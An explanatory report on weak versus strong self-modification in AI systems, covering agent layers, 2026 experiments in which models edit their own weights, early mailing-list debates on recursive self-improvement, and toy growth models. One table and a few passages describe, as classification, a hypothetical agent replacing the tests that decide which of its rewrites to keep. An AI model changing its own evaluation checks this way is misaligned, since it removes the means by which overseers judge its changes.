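# Strong and weak self-modification in AI systems, and whether understanding one's own code changes it

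## What is an AI system's "code", and what counts as changing it?

Self-modification is any change an AI system makes to its stored information, to the numbers that determine its behaviour, or to the programs that run and train it. It is weak if it changes what the system knows, and strong if it changes the mechanism by which the system learns and thinks. The idea is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society in February 1947 that a machine able to alter its own instructions would have a mechanism for learning from experience. He then added that "this of course does not get us very far", as quoted in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

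Two groups took the idea further in November 2026. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a mid-sized language model access and edit its own internal numbers. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried the same with a much smaller model. Whether either model changed its "code" depends on what "code" means for a system built in layers.

### The layers of one agent

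A small company might use an AI agent to maintain its billing software. The agent is built around a language model, a neural network that continues a text one fragment (a token) at a time. The model is open and has 27 billion weights, which the company has downloaded to a rented server. When a customer complains that her invoice shows the wrong tax, the agent opens the relevant files, finds the fault, rewrites three lines and runs the tests.

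The lowest level is the hardware, mostly processors that multiply large tables of numbers. The running program, which engineers call an inference engine, loads the network, turns text into numbers, passes them through each layer and picks the next token. It also defines the network's fixed architecture, including how many layers there are, how they connect and what each one computes. The weights come in a separate file. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen3.6-27B* that the file for a model of this size takes up 55.6 gigabytes, or about two bytes per weight. A training program produced the weights months earlier on the developer's machines, and the company's server has no copy of that program.

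The scaffold is an ordinary program around the model that supplies instructions, carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. The context is the text the model reads as it works: the instructions, the complaint, the contents of the files and the model's own output so far. Some scaffolds also save notes that the agent writes and paste them into the context next time.

In practice, these parts can change separately. Willison (2026), in *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally*, describes how Dan Woods ran a model with 397 billion weights on a laptop with 48 gigabytes of memory, although even a compressed copy of the model took up 120 gigabytes of disk. Each token needs only some of the weights, so Woods's program read those from the disk as needed. The machine and the running program were new, while the weights were a compressed version of the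 published ones.

| Layer | What it does | Can the agent read it? | Can the agent write to it? | When it normally changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Carries out the arithmetic | Only its specifications | No | When someone replaces the machine |
| Running program | Computes the next token from weights and context | Yes, if the source is on the server | With permission, and after a restart | At software updates |
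| Training program | Sets the weights | Only if the developer has published it | Not the developer's copy | Between one model and the next |
| Weights | Determine how the network responds | As a file of numbers, if the model is open | With permission, and after reloading the file | During training |
| Scaffold | Supplies instructions, tools and memory | Often | Sometimes | Whenever its programmers edit it |
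| Context | Holds the text of the current task | Yes | Yes, with every token | Constantly, until the session ends |
| Stored notes | Carry text from one session to the next | Yes | Yes | Whenever the agent saves one |

The middle columns depend more on permissions than on the model's abilities. As IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* points out, outsiders can inspect the insides of open-weight models but not of closed ones such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. An agent built on a closed model is also an outsider, because its scaffold sends text to a remote server and gets text back. Fan and colleagues had to give their model its weights and a workspace in which to edit them, but the edits went into a copy, and the model doing the editing kept its original weights for the whole session. Ling and colleagues let each edit that passed a test become part of the editor for the next round.

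### Training and use

The smallest complete example of a language model is probably microgpt, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in February 2026. In about 200 lines of code, it trains a very small model and then runs it. His post, reprinted by MarketNews, lists the parts: a dataset, a tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), a network architecture, code for computing gradients, an optimizer, a training loop and an inference loop. Karpathy wrote that everything else is "just efficiency."

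The training loop takes a name from a list and has the network predict each letter from the letters before it. It scores the prediction with a number called the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct letter. For each weight it computes a gradient, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and the optimizer then moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. In its simplest form the rule is

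θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. (Karpathy's script uses a refinement of this rule called Adam.) Training takes about a minute on a MacBook, according to the walk-through *microgpt demystifying llms*, and after 500 steps the loss has dropped from 3.3, the value for blind guessing among 27 tokens, to about 2.37. That is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among eleven.

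The inference loop only runs the network forward, picks a letter, appends it and repeats, leaving θ unchanged. *Learning LLMs Through MicroGPT* splits the script into modules, and one of the first questions it then considers is what a finished model still needs in order to run. The model can run without the dataset, the gradient machinery or the optimizer.

Commercial models follow the same division on a much larger scale. Fan and colleagues write that developers train a model once, freeze it and deploy it, and that improving it afterwards takes specialists and large clusters of machines. A user talking to the model can change only its context. Suppose the billing agent finds out that the company rounds tax on each line of an invoice rather than on the total. With that fact in its context, it gets the rest of the afternoon's invoices right, using the same 27 billion numbers as in the morning.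 If it saves the fact in a note, the next day's session will start with that fact in its context, but the agent will go back to making the mistake if someone deletes the note.

### What the source code leaves out

Replacing microgpt's list of names with a list of cities or Pokémon produces a model that invents cities or Pokémon, without any other change to the code. Someone who had only the source code could not tell which of these models it had produced.

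Karpathy has also written a full ChatGPT-like system, which Willison puts at around 8,000 lines. Training it for four hours on a rented machine costs about $100 and produces a model with about 561 million weights that can hold a shaky conversation. Training for twelve hours, with the extra eight spent adjusting the weights, produces one that slightly outperforms GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019.

According to Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, a network's architecture and weights together fully specify what it does with every possible input. Without the architecture, the weights are a long list of numbers with no rule for combining them. But the architecture fits on a few pages, while the weights fill 55.6 gigabytes and hold a good deal of what the model can recall. Two former OpenAI employees have built a site that tests which people language models can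 identify without a web search. The Decoder's *Website "In the Weights" shows whether AI models know who you are* reports that Mozart and Taylor Swift score at the top, and that other people are less likely to appear at all when the model is smaller.

So an agent that reads its own source code learns roughly what a textbook diagram would show. For the model that Ling and colleagues used, it would find 24 layers, three-quarters of which use a form of attention that needs less computation. Attention is the operation that lets a network draw on earlier parts of a text. The file would not explain why the agent misread a tax rule. The people who build these models have the same difficulty. Emmanuel Ameisen, who studies the insides of models at Anthropic, said on O'Reilly's podcast *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability* that models are "almost grown" rather than written like a program. His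 team switches parts off to see what stops working, which he compares to finding out how a mouse works.

Reading the weights themselves is a separate problem, and there has been some progress. In early November 2026, Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could recognise from the raw numbers that a small network had learned to play the video game Pong. A day after that paper drew wide attention, Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that Qwen had succeeded on one of the paper's examples.

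There are two large caveats. Astra worked on models thousands of times smaller than itself, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, and Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher not involved in the work, thinks the ability probably emerged only because Astra had trained on earlier experiments by humans.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model that reads its own weights can understand them. When Ling and colleagues listed the weights of their 0.8-billion-weight model in layer order, 62% of its valid edits fell in the first layer, apparently because that layer came first in the list. Its most successful edit on one maths test multiplied some numbers by −1.979, but the model explained the edit as removing a mistaken multiplication by about −1.979. The 27-billion-weight model did better. Fan and colleagues report that it located the damaged part of a copy of itself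 after being told only that some values in the copy were corrupt. But that fault had a single, artificial cause, and locating it falls far short of explaining how the model reads a tax rule.

### The brain beside the machine

The brain has rough counterparts to most of these layers. Genes, with the cell types and broad wiring plan that develop from them, resemble the architecture and the training program. Synapses, the connections between neurons, resemble the weights, since their strengths change with experience. The momentary firing of neurons resembles the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text, and the context serves partly as short-term memory. The training program is much smaller than the weights, and the genome is likewise much smaller than a list of the brain's synapses would be. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a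 gigabyte, while estimates of the number of synapses run to a hundred trillion or more, too many for the genome to specify individually.

The comparison with the brain first fails because the brain doesn't separate training from use. Fan and colleagues remark in passing, in a paper about computers, that the brain changes itself with each success and failure as it works, without a separate training run. The billing agent, by contrast, can process a thousand invoices without any change to its weights.

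Brains and AI systems also differ in their hardware. A weights file can be copied exactly and run on a server or a laptop, whereas a synapse both stores information and processes it, and stays where it grew. People also can't open their own synapses as a file. Genes differ from a training program too, because every neuron carries them and uses them throughout life, while the agent's training program is stored at another company.

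### When data is a program

Engineers usually call the weights data, because the running program loads them much as it would load a photograph. Yet the weights settle most of what the agent does, which is what people expect of a program. Both descriptions are correct. Three lines of Python, a common programming language, show why:

```
text = "2+2"
len(text)     # gives 3
eval(text)    # gives 4
```

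The first line stores three characters. The second counts them, as it would count the letters in "cat". The third passes the same characters to the interpreter, the program that carries out Python instructions, which returns a sum. The results differ only because of what another program does with the text. The textbook chapter *Interpreters for Languages with Abstraction*, from Composing Programs, explains that the same is true of every program in an interpreted language. The interpreter treats the program a user types as a string of words to process by fixed rules.

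In *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012) describe a computer as a stack of levels, each with its own set of actions. At a given level, a program is a structure of actions that the level can execute, and data are the parts it cannot execute. A program at one level can therefore be data at another. An item can be only one of the two at a time, so using it as both at once requires a duplicate.

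The billing agent has many such cases. The server runs the agent's scaffold as a program, but when the agent opens the scaffold's source file, the contents enter its context as text, just like the customer's complaint. Every program on the machine treats a saved note that reads "run the tests before replying" as data, but the note can still change the agent's behavior much as an extra line in the scaffold would. Some researchers treat weights as a way of writing programs. In *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues train one network to produce the weights of another, so that a user who names a prime number p gets a network meant to compute (a + b) mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

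The claim that an agent "changed its code" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which level changed. Thórisson and colleagues do not count learning that only adjusts a program's parameters as self-programming, because it does not assemble a new program out of actions. They concede, though, that the program is in a sense no longer the same. Their definition suits a program with a few adjustable thresholds, but it is harder to accept for a language model, whose parameters hold nearly all of its competence.

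Programs that overwrite their own instructions have existed since the 1940s, and most do so for mundane reasons. One old IBM mainframe routine read a file record by record and had to open the file only on the first pass. To avoid checking every time whether the file was open, it began with an instruction that did nothing, and on the first pass it overwrote that instruction with a jump past the opening step. The kernel of the Linux operating system still patches its own instructions at start-up to suit the processor it is running on. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves to escape detection. Programmers otherwise tend to be wary of the technique because code that changes as it runs is hard to analyse.

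A Linux kernel can patch itself ten thousand times without learning anything. The billing agent could likewise rewrite its entire running program and double its speed, but still give the same answers. A tiny edit to the weights can matter far more. One of the models that Ling and colleagues selected from 24 runs differed from the original in only 16 of about 800 million weights, yet it scored 24.2% on a standard set of maths problems, up from 7.0%.

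## Where does the line between weak and strong self-modification fall?

The line between weak and strong self-modification has to depend on which part of the system a change affects, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its depth. The two terms come from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a book chapter that reached print in 2007. He was writing about self-improvement, which is a narrower subject than self-modification. He split any process of improvement into a store of content, such as genes or knowledge, and an improver that works on it.

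### A constant improver or a changing one

In a weakly self-improving process, the content grows while the improver stays about as intelligent as before. Yudkowsky's examples are the evolution of the human line and the growth of human culture. Natural selection worked on our ancestors' genes, and each adaptation for intelligence or language made others possible. Adaptation sped up, but natural selection became no more intelligent. Culture then grew much faster, because the more people know, the more easily they learn, but their brains hardly changed.

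In a strongly self-improving process, improving the content also makes the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky had no existing example and thought nature offered none. He instead described a "seed AI", a system built to understand and rewrite its own workings.

Suppose such a system rewrites the routine that its programmers wrote for searching its memory. It then becomes partly responsible for how well its memory works. Any later gain in its general intelligence, even one that the programmers supply, gives it a chance to improve the routine again. Yudkowsky didn't assume that this chain would continue. The second round of improvements need not make a third possible, and a system that has taken over only a few small components will leave most of the work to its programmers. An optimizing compiler, which turns source code into faster machine code, stops early because it applies a fixed set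 of tricks and eventually runs out of places to use them.

He also warned against predicting a seed AI's growth from the growth of culture. Culture grew quickly because its improver, the human brain, was already powerful. A seed AI would start with a weak improver, so its progress could be slower than exponential at first and faster than exponential later.

### What feedback does to growth

A toy model makes the warning concrete. Let C stand for a system's capability, which starts at 1 and grows at the rate

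dC/dt = 0.1 C^p

A fixed improver gives p = 1. The improver contributes the constant 0.1, and C appears once because existing content makes new content easier to add. If the improver also gets better in proportion to C, 0.1 becomes 0.1C and p rises to 2.

Improvements may also become harder to find as the easy ones run out. If difficulty grows as C^1.5, it grows faster than the ability of an improver that gains in proportion to C, and p = 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. For a fixed improver facing the same difficulty, p = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

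| Improver | Difficulty | p | C(t) | C at t = 9 | Time to reach C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Constant | 1 | e^(0.1t) | 2.46 | 23 |
| Improving | Constant | 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 10 | 9 |
| Improving | Rising | 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 2.10 | 43 |
| Fixed | Rising | −0.5 | (1 + 0.15t)^(2/3) | 1.77 | 204 |

With p = 2, the formula gives an infinite C at t = 10. No real system can reach infinite C, so the equation must stop applying before then. With p = 0.5, a system that keeps improving its own improver still falls behind a fixed improver that works on easier problems, so strong self-modification does not by itself mean faster growth. It does help when the problems are equally hard (2.10 with it, 1.77 without).

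The starting value of C also matters. If C begins at 0.1 instead of 1, the fixed improver with p = 1 reaches C = 1 at about t = 23, while the system with p = 2 takes until t = 90. The p = 2 system overtakes the fixed improver only just before t = 100, where its formula diverges.

Arguments for runaway improvement usually contain an assumption about how hard each further improvement will be. The philosopher David Chalmers argues by induction that if one AI can build a slightly better one, a long enough series of generations leads to superintelligence. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, points out that the proof depends on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that every gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system. That assumption fails if the difficulty of designing a better system grows faster than the ability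 to do it.

Yudkowsky took a stronger position in December 2008. According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a capable process applied to itself should either flatline or explode, and is very unlikely to progress at anything like a human pace. In the toy model, p = 1 does divide explosive growth from everything slower, but the system with p = 0.5 doesn't flatline. It reaches 4 at t = 20 and 16 at t = 60, and every value of p between 0 and 1 gives similarly steady, unspectacular growth. Whether real self-improvement falls in that range depends on how fast the problems get harder, which the equation doesn't determine.

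The shape of a growth curve doesn't show which kind of process produced it. Hines (2009), in *simplistic models of capability growth*, posted six growth equations to a mailing list, with a brief story for each of the first four. In Yudkowsky's scheme, the equation with p = 1, which gives exponential growth, describes culture under a fixed brain. Hines uses the same equation to describe a system that tries to improve itself and gets faster and faster at it.

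### Three kinds of brain

Yudkowsky and others had argued over the distinction on the SL4 mailing list since at least February 2002. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was designing a system called Novamente, proposed three kinds of self-modification there and described each as a kind of brain. The human brain keeps its low-level learning rules and its basic ways of representing knowledge, but learns and modifies higher-level ones. An "uber-brain" could also insert new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct. A third brain could rebuild itself at the molecular level and replace its neurons with something else.

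In *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky (2002) answered that the human brain seemed to match his weak processes, which he described as learning, while the two imaginary brains seemed to match his strong ones. He thought the difference between the uber-brain and the molecular brain was roughly the difference between a mind that deliberately edits its thoughts and one that deliberately edits its source code.

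The human case fits the weak category less neatly than this suggests. Goertzel had said that the human brain modifies its high-level learning algorithms. A student who stops rereading her notes and starts testing herself has changed how she learns, and she may learn everything afterwards faster. Her improver stays constant only if "improver" means the rules by which her synapses change, not her study habits. The reply's mapping therefore changes the test for strong self-modification from whether the improver changes, as in the chapter, to whether its lowest layer does.

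On the same day, Christian Szegedy, then at the University of Bonn, raised a different objection in *Re: Seed AI milestones* (2002), which was that Goertzel had confused the material of a mind with its abstract structure. Almost any reasonably rich system is a universal computer, able to carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. New neurotransmitters therefore can't make an impossible thought possible, but they can reduce the computing resources that some thoughts require. Anyone who wants to prove a difference between the three kinds must choose tasks, measure the resources each requires and show a gap. Szegedy considered such proofs close to hopeless.

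His argument rules out a line based on what a system can compute in principle. It leaves room for a line based on the time and other resources a computation takes. Those resources decide most practical questions, since a plan that takes a thousand years to compute would arrive too late to be useful.

Goertzel softened his position somewhat within weeks. *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (Goertzel, 2002) replaced the three brains with three quantities. "Noetic" self-modification is a change of state that makes a system more intelligent. "Dynamical" self-modification also makes it more intelligent, but by changing the patterns by which its states change, which is to say how it thinks. "Substructural" self-modification changes its basic components. His example of a substructural change is a chip in a person's brain that multiplies a ten-digit number by a nine-digit one in a tenth of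 a second. He admitted he couldn't say how this differed in quality from learning a new mental skill, which also lets a person do something she couldn't do before. The difference seemed to be "mainly one of extent".

He kept the category anyway because a finite system that never changes its basic components must eventually reach a limit. He also noted that a system's way of thinking can change while its low-level machinery stays the same, which is hard to reconcile with classifying every change above the level of the neurons as "weak".

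Later contributors made the same point in terms of programming. Goertzel (2011), in *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features*, called the distinction between self-programming and learning "slippery", because learning changes a system's internal state and nobody has a clear way to separate that state from the system's programming. In *Re: A model of RSI* (2008), an SL4 contributor who signed as Denis had gone further and called self-rewriting an illusion. His example was a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The program keeps a list of moves still to make. Someone who mistook this list for the program itself would think the program was constantly rewriting itself, although the instructions that manage the list never change.

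Denis is right that a changing program usually has a fixed one underneath. But the argument also applies to a seed AI that has replaced every line its programmers wrote, since some processor still executes the new lines by fixed rules. Defining both cases as weak removes the distinction Yudkowsky wanted to draw.

### Baum's fixed auctioneer

The most probing criticism came in July 2006 from Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*. Yudkowsky (2006) quotes it at length in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes* and answers it point by point.

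Baum suggested that the highest level of an intelligent system may contain very little knowledge. He had in mind a market-like program in which many modules bid for the right to act and an auctioneer picks the highest bid. The auctioneer is a fixed piece of code with no information about what the bids are for, yet the system can become as intelligent as you like if the modules beneath it improve. A system could therefore gain all the benefits of strong self-improvement without any change to its top level.

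Yudkowsky replied that this had little to do with his subject. He argued that a system uses its whole intelligence to improve itself, and that it matters little whether the improvements occur at the top level or below it. He also doubted that "top level" describes brains well, since he counted at least three centres of gravity in the human brain.

Baum establishes that a fixed part need not hold a system back. One of Hines's equations shows when it will. Suppose every cycle of a system's work passes through a part it can modify, with speed m, and a part it can't, with speed n. The overall speed is then 1/(1/n + 1/m). If both parts run at 10 cycles a second, the system runs at 5. Raising m to 90 brings it to 9, and no further improvement to that part can take it past 10. A slow fixed part is therefore a serious limit, but an auctioneer that only compares numbers is very fast, so the limit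 it sets is high.

That doesn't make the distinction empty, because every system has a fixed part somewhere. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) argues that even a hypothetical agent able to observe and change any aspect of itself would keep something fixed in its hardware, its most basic operations and the laws of physics. If one fixed part were enough to make a process weak, no process could be strong.

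The auctioneer also determines what wins, which an equation about speed leaves out. If the bids reward the wrong thing, every module beneath the auctioneer will get better at the wrong thing.

Baum also argued that culture improves how people think. He held that language let people pass on ways of thinking as well as facts, and that these improve thought "in a core way". His examples were the axiomatic method, recursion, and much of our skill at working out what other people believe, which he thought people had built up partly through bedtime stories and fiction. If culture improves the thinking that produces further improvements, then Yudkowsky's main example of a weak process is really a strong one. Baum said he could see no real distinction between weak and strong processes.

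Yudkowsky accepted that much of human mental software may be cultural, but he thought the real power lay in what he called firmware, the evolved machinery that the software runs on. A person told to try to falsify her theories may learn something important about how to think. The same words would do nothing for a rock they were carved on, and little for a chimpanzee. Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate with people, picked up interesting parts of the human repertoire but could never have gone to college. Yudkowsky compared cultural lessons to instructions for pulling levers on a machine that people didn't build and can't see.

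He then pointed out, in what he called a cheap shot, that nobody can speed up their neurons from 200 hertz to 200 megahertz just by thinking, or expand their mind onto a hundred times as much brain that way. He took this to illustrate a general rule that reaching lower levels of a system brings more power.

The reply shows that culture leaves some levels of the mind untouched and that access to them would be very valuable. It doesn't show that culture leaves the improver constant, and the phrase "further down" suggests that self-modification comes in degrees of strength. Yudkowsky had no demonstration of large gains from changing the firmware and said only that they were "a good bet".

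The hardware example is also weak because, in the toy model, faster neurons raise the constant 0.1 and leave p alone. Doubling the constant takes C(9) from 2.46 to 6.05, but growth stays exponential. The exponent rises only if the faster thinker uses its speed to build a still faster one, and then does so again. Yampolskiy makes this distinction explicitly. He doesn't count buying more memory of a kind the system already has as recursive self-improvement, because the system becomes more capable without getting better at improving itself. Inventing a faster type of memory would count.

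Yudkowsky also revised his own examples in the reply. He would now call the growth of culture accelerating, not exponential, and he doubted that the human line had accelerated at all. He would now say that it should be possible to build some minds that are strongly self-improving processes, not that a seed AI is one. He stood by the distinction itself. Baum's and Yudkowsky's arguments leave the distinction usable for comparing systems, as long as the speaker says which part counts as the improver.

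### What other schemes let a system change

Later writers drew the line in other places, often using the same terms. They differ first over whether a change has to be an improvement. The lowest level on Yampolskiy's scale is mere modification, in which a program disguises its code from virus scanners or rival engineers but keeps the same algorithm. Weak self-improvement tunes the program to its surroundings. Strong, or recursive, self-improvement can replace the whole algorithm more than once, and each version must be better than the last at producing the next.

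According to Yampolskiy, weak self-modification soon stops producing improvements. An optimizing compiler applied to its own source code may become 20% more efficient on the first pass and 3% more efficient on the second, but after a few more passes it stops improving. The compiler rewrites the program that does the improving, so for two rounds it looks strong by the wording of Yudkowsky's definition. Yampolskiy calls it weak because it never finds a better way of compiling.

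When he wrote the paper, Yampolskiy knew of no working software capable of strong self-modification. Yet he credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first concrete algorithms for it, including neural networks that inspect and change the rule by which their own weights change. These statements are consistent only if strong self-modification requires both changing the learning rule and continuing to improve as a result. A longer version of the paper, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), adds an analysis of how the limits of computation restrict such a process.

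Thórisson and colleagues sort systems only by how deep their self-modification goes. At level one, a system composes programs from a fixed set of basic actions. At level two, it also creates new basic actions. At level three, it can change the principles it uses to do either, which may mean replacing programs its designers supplied. Some program has to control each level, so the levels can't continue forever. They expect systems with more levels to be more flexible but also less stable and harder to analyse, and they warn that a system that can program itself has more ways to go wrong than an ordinary one.

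Schaul seems at first to contradict them, but the claim is only about the best performance an agent could reach. Schaul places self-modifying agents on a spectrum, according to how much of themselves they can change and how much of their own workings they can observe, and argues that unfreezing a part can only raise that limit, because the agent could always set the part back to its old value. Schaul adds that the dynamics of learning might get in the way, so an agent with a higher limit can still usually perform worse.

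Schaul also uses "recursive self-improvement" differently, requiring only that an agent's outputs return to it as inputs and that its performance improves. He imagines a closed system that writes mathematical proofs, checks them with a verifier, stores useful lemmas and eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis. Its learning rule could stay the same throughout, which would make its self-modification weak in Yudkowsky's terms.

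Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, separates three things that the other schemes tend to run together: the rules a system acts on, the mechanisms that change those rules, and the criteria that decide which changes to keep. He then names four regimes after the deepest thing that changes:

- In the fixed regime, the system acts but its organisation stays as it was.
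- In the local regime, it changes low-level rules such as weights or associations.
- In the structural regime, it changes a control rule or a mechanism of learning.
- In the evaluative regime, it changes a criterion by which it had judged changes.

In a standard model of conditioning, the strength V of a dog's association between a bell and food changes after each trial by ΔV = αβ(λ − V), where λ is the greatest strength the food can support, and α and β set the speed of learning. The change is local when V changes and the formula stays the same, but it would be structural if experience altered the formula.

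Koch treats the depth of self-modification as independent of self-knowledge. A system can change its learning mechanism without representing what it is doing, and it can hold a detailed description of itself that has no effect on anything. He also insists that anyone claiming self-modification must specify where the system ends. Ordinary training changes a neural network from outside. If the system includes both the network and its training program, the same change counts as local self-modification by the larger system, but the network itself gains no new power.

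The evaluative regime is the hardest to enter because any definite decision to replace a criterion has to rely on some criterion that stays fixed during the decision. If the old criterion is used to approve its successor, then in a sense the old one still determines the choice. Koch finds no uncontroversial example in artificial systems. He observes that in the usual methods of adjusting a model with human feedback, either people control the criterion from outside or some higher criterion stays fixed.

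Some writers have made this regime the test of genuine self-improvement. *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008) ruled out any simulation that varies agents at random and selects among them with a fitness function "not of the agent's choosing." Yampolskiy leaves the matter open, asking whether a self-improving system might have to keep some code unchanged, such as its goals or the module that verifies its work, much as distantly related species share stretches of DNA that have barely changed. Such a system could be strong in his sense without ever changing its evaluator.

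Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, has the strictest criterion for strong self-modification, which covers changes to a system's evaluators, its self-models and the tests by which anyone could recognise it as the same system. Formally, the system's possible states are vectors. An update operator U changes the state, a difference operator D labels the parts, and an operator R builds the system's picture of itself from those labels. Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. Self-modification is weak if some part or property that fixes the system's identity commutes with all three operators, and so survives the update intact. It is strong if the update does not commute with the projector for any part (the operator that picks out that part and discards the rest). Perrier argues that a strongly self-modifying system has no unconditional identity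 over time and remains the same system only relative to something that an observer decides to hold fixed.

The formal definition covers more than Perrier can have intended. Suppose a traffic light has three states, and each update moves it from red to green, green to amber, or amber to red. Let D give each state its own label, and let the light's picture of itself be D. The update carries every state into another, so it commutes with none of the three projectors, and the traffic light meets the definition of strong self-modification. The algebra doesn't require the parts to be components of a design rather than passing states, though a defender might argue that they should be. Whoever chooses the parts must therefore separate deep changes from shallow ones.

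Perrier and Koch also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a real program that rewrites its own code. Perrier writes that the program alters the evaluative framework along with its policies, but not everything that fixes its identity. Koch writes that its selection criteria come from outside the program.

Five changes that the billing agent might make to itself show how far the verdicts diverge.

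| What the agent does | Thórisson and colleagues | Yampolskiy | Koch | Usage here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambles the names in its scaffold's source file | Not self-programming | Modification | Fixed | Neither |
| Saves a note that this company rounds tax on each line | Not self-programming | Weak | Local | Weak |
| Strings existing commands into a script that checks rounding | Level one | Weak | Local | Weak |
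| Rewrites the routine that decides which lessons to save | Level three | Strong only if later rewrites get better too | Structural | Strong |
| Replaces the tests that decide which rewrites to keep | Level three | Strong only if later rewrites get better too | Evaluative | Strong, with a new evaluation criterion |

On Perrier's intended reading all five are weak, because the company could still identify the agent by its weights, its server and its job.

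### The usage adopted here, and its hard cases

In the rest of this report, self-modification is strong if it changes the mechanism by which a system learns, thinks or improves, and weak if it changes only knowledge, skills or records. Neither term implies that a change is large or beneficial. A clumsy rewrite of the learning routine is strong even if it ruins the agent. Changing the evaluation criterion, the test a system uses to decide whether a change is an improvement, is also strong, but it needs separate mention because a system may rewrite nearly everything else without changing that test.

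This line is close to the one between Koch's local and structural regimes, but his structural regime also includes changes to control rules. By his definition, a person in a card-sorting test who switches from sorting by colour to sorting by shape has made a structural change. Here that switch counts as weak self-modification, because the person still learns in the same way.

Notes about method are harder to classify. Suppose the billing agent saves the instruction "after every failed repair, write down which assumption was wrong, and read the list before starting the next one". This change is weak, because the note is a record and the machinery that saves and reads notes hasn't changed. Yet the agent may learn faster from then on, like the student who began to test herself. Under a test Koch suggests, a local change should alter what a system has learned, while a structural one should alter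 how it learns across several tasks. The company could give the agent five unfamiliar invoicing systems with and without the note and compare how quickly it masters each. If the note helps with all five, the change is weak by definition but has the effect of a strong one.

Weights pose a different difficulty because they hold both a language model's knowledge and its ways of thinking. An edit to them might insert a tax rule or change how the model works through every problem, and the evidence for which it did must again come mainly from the model's behaviour. The case is clearer when the edited model makes the next edit, as it did for Ling and colleagues, because the first edit has then changed the improver, whether or not it made the improver better.

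An agent that moves itself to a faster server has performed neither weak nor strong self-modification, since it runs the same computation in less time. If a company's engineers retrain the model on the agent's logs, the agent hasn't modified itself either, although the company and the agent, taken as one system, have modified themselves.

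## Does studying one's own architecture change it?

Suppose the billing agent is allowed to read its scaffold's source file but not edit it. Reading the whole file adds several thousand characters to the server's memory. If that counted as self-modification, no system could study its own architecture without modifying it, and the distinction between weak and strong self-modification would disappear for any system that studied itself.

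### The argument in steps

The argument has no standard statement, so the version below is a reconstruction:

1. To understand something, a system has to store a representation of it.
2. Storing a representation changes the system physically.
3. The part that changes belongs to the system's architecture.
4. A system that comes to understand its own architecture therefore changes that architecture.

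The most closely related texts support only parts of the claim that studying one's own architecture changes it, and some give reason to doubt the claim. The example of culture in *Seed AI milestones* counts against it, because human knowledge, including knowledge of the brain, grew while brains hardly changed.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came closer in his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). In a section called *B-Brains*, he divides a brain into two parts. The A-brain senses and acts on the outside world, while the B-brain connects only to the A-brain. B might notice that A keeps repeating itself and make it stop, or that A is lost in detail and push it towards a broader view. B can do this without knowing what A's work is about, much as a management consultant can help a client without mastering the client's profession. But B can also do harm if it misreads what A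 is doing. For example, if A is adding up a long column of numbers, B may mistake the work for a pointless loop and interrupt it.

In Minsky's design, B changes A by intervening, but it could watch A without ever intervening. B stores what it learns about A in itself, so studying A changes B but not A. The argument that studying one's own architecture changes it works only if the part that stores the knowledge is also the part being studied. The design allows for this case too, because A and B can watch each other, and every new record in B would then change what A is watching. Minsky warns that if they watch each other too closely, "anything could happen" and the whole system might become unstable.

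A system could avoid most of this by studying itself piece by piece. In *Reflective Thinking*, from his later book *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky argues that no system could practically see all its own details at once, and that a humanlike mind would need several incomplete self-models instead.

### Three systems that study themselves

The premise most open to doubt is that storage belongs to the architecture. It is more plausible for some systems than for others, and most plausible for people. A medical student who remembers a lecture on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories, has changed the strengths of some of her synapses, perhaps including some in her hippocampus. Brains store and process information in the same tissue, so the change affects the machinery she thinks with.

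Whether a student changes her own architecture by studying it depends on what counts as architecture. Minsky's essay *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do* proposes dividing the brain into parts that change quickly and parts that change slowly, but he adds that nobody yet knows enough about the brain to do this properly. If every synapse counts as architecture, studying the brain changes the student's architecture, but so would learning French verbs.

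This result is the same whatever the lecture is about. The student has learned how memories form, but hers still form in the same way as before. As Minsky (1984) observed, people don't know that thinking happens in the brain until somebody tells them. The student learns facts about neurons from outside, as she does French verbs, and these facts affect her neurons no more directly than the verbs do.

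A program that reads its own source file is a simpler case. In Python it takes one line:

```
source = open(__file__).read()
```

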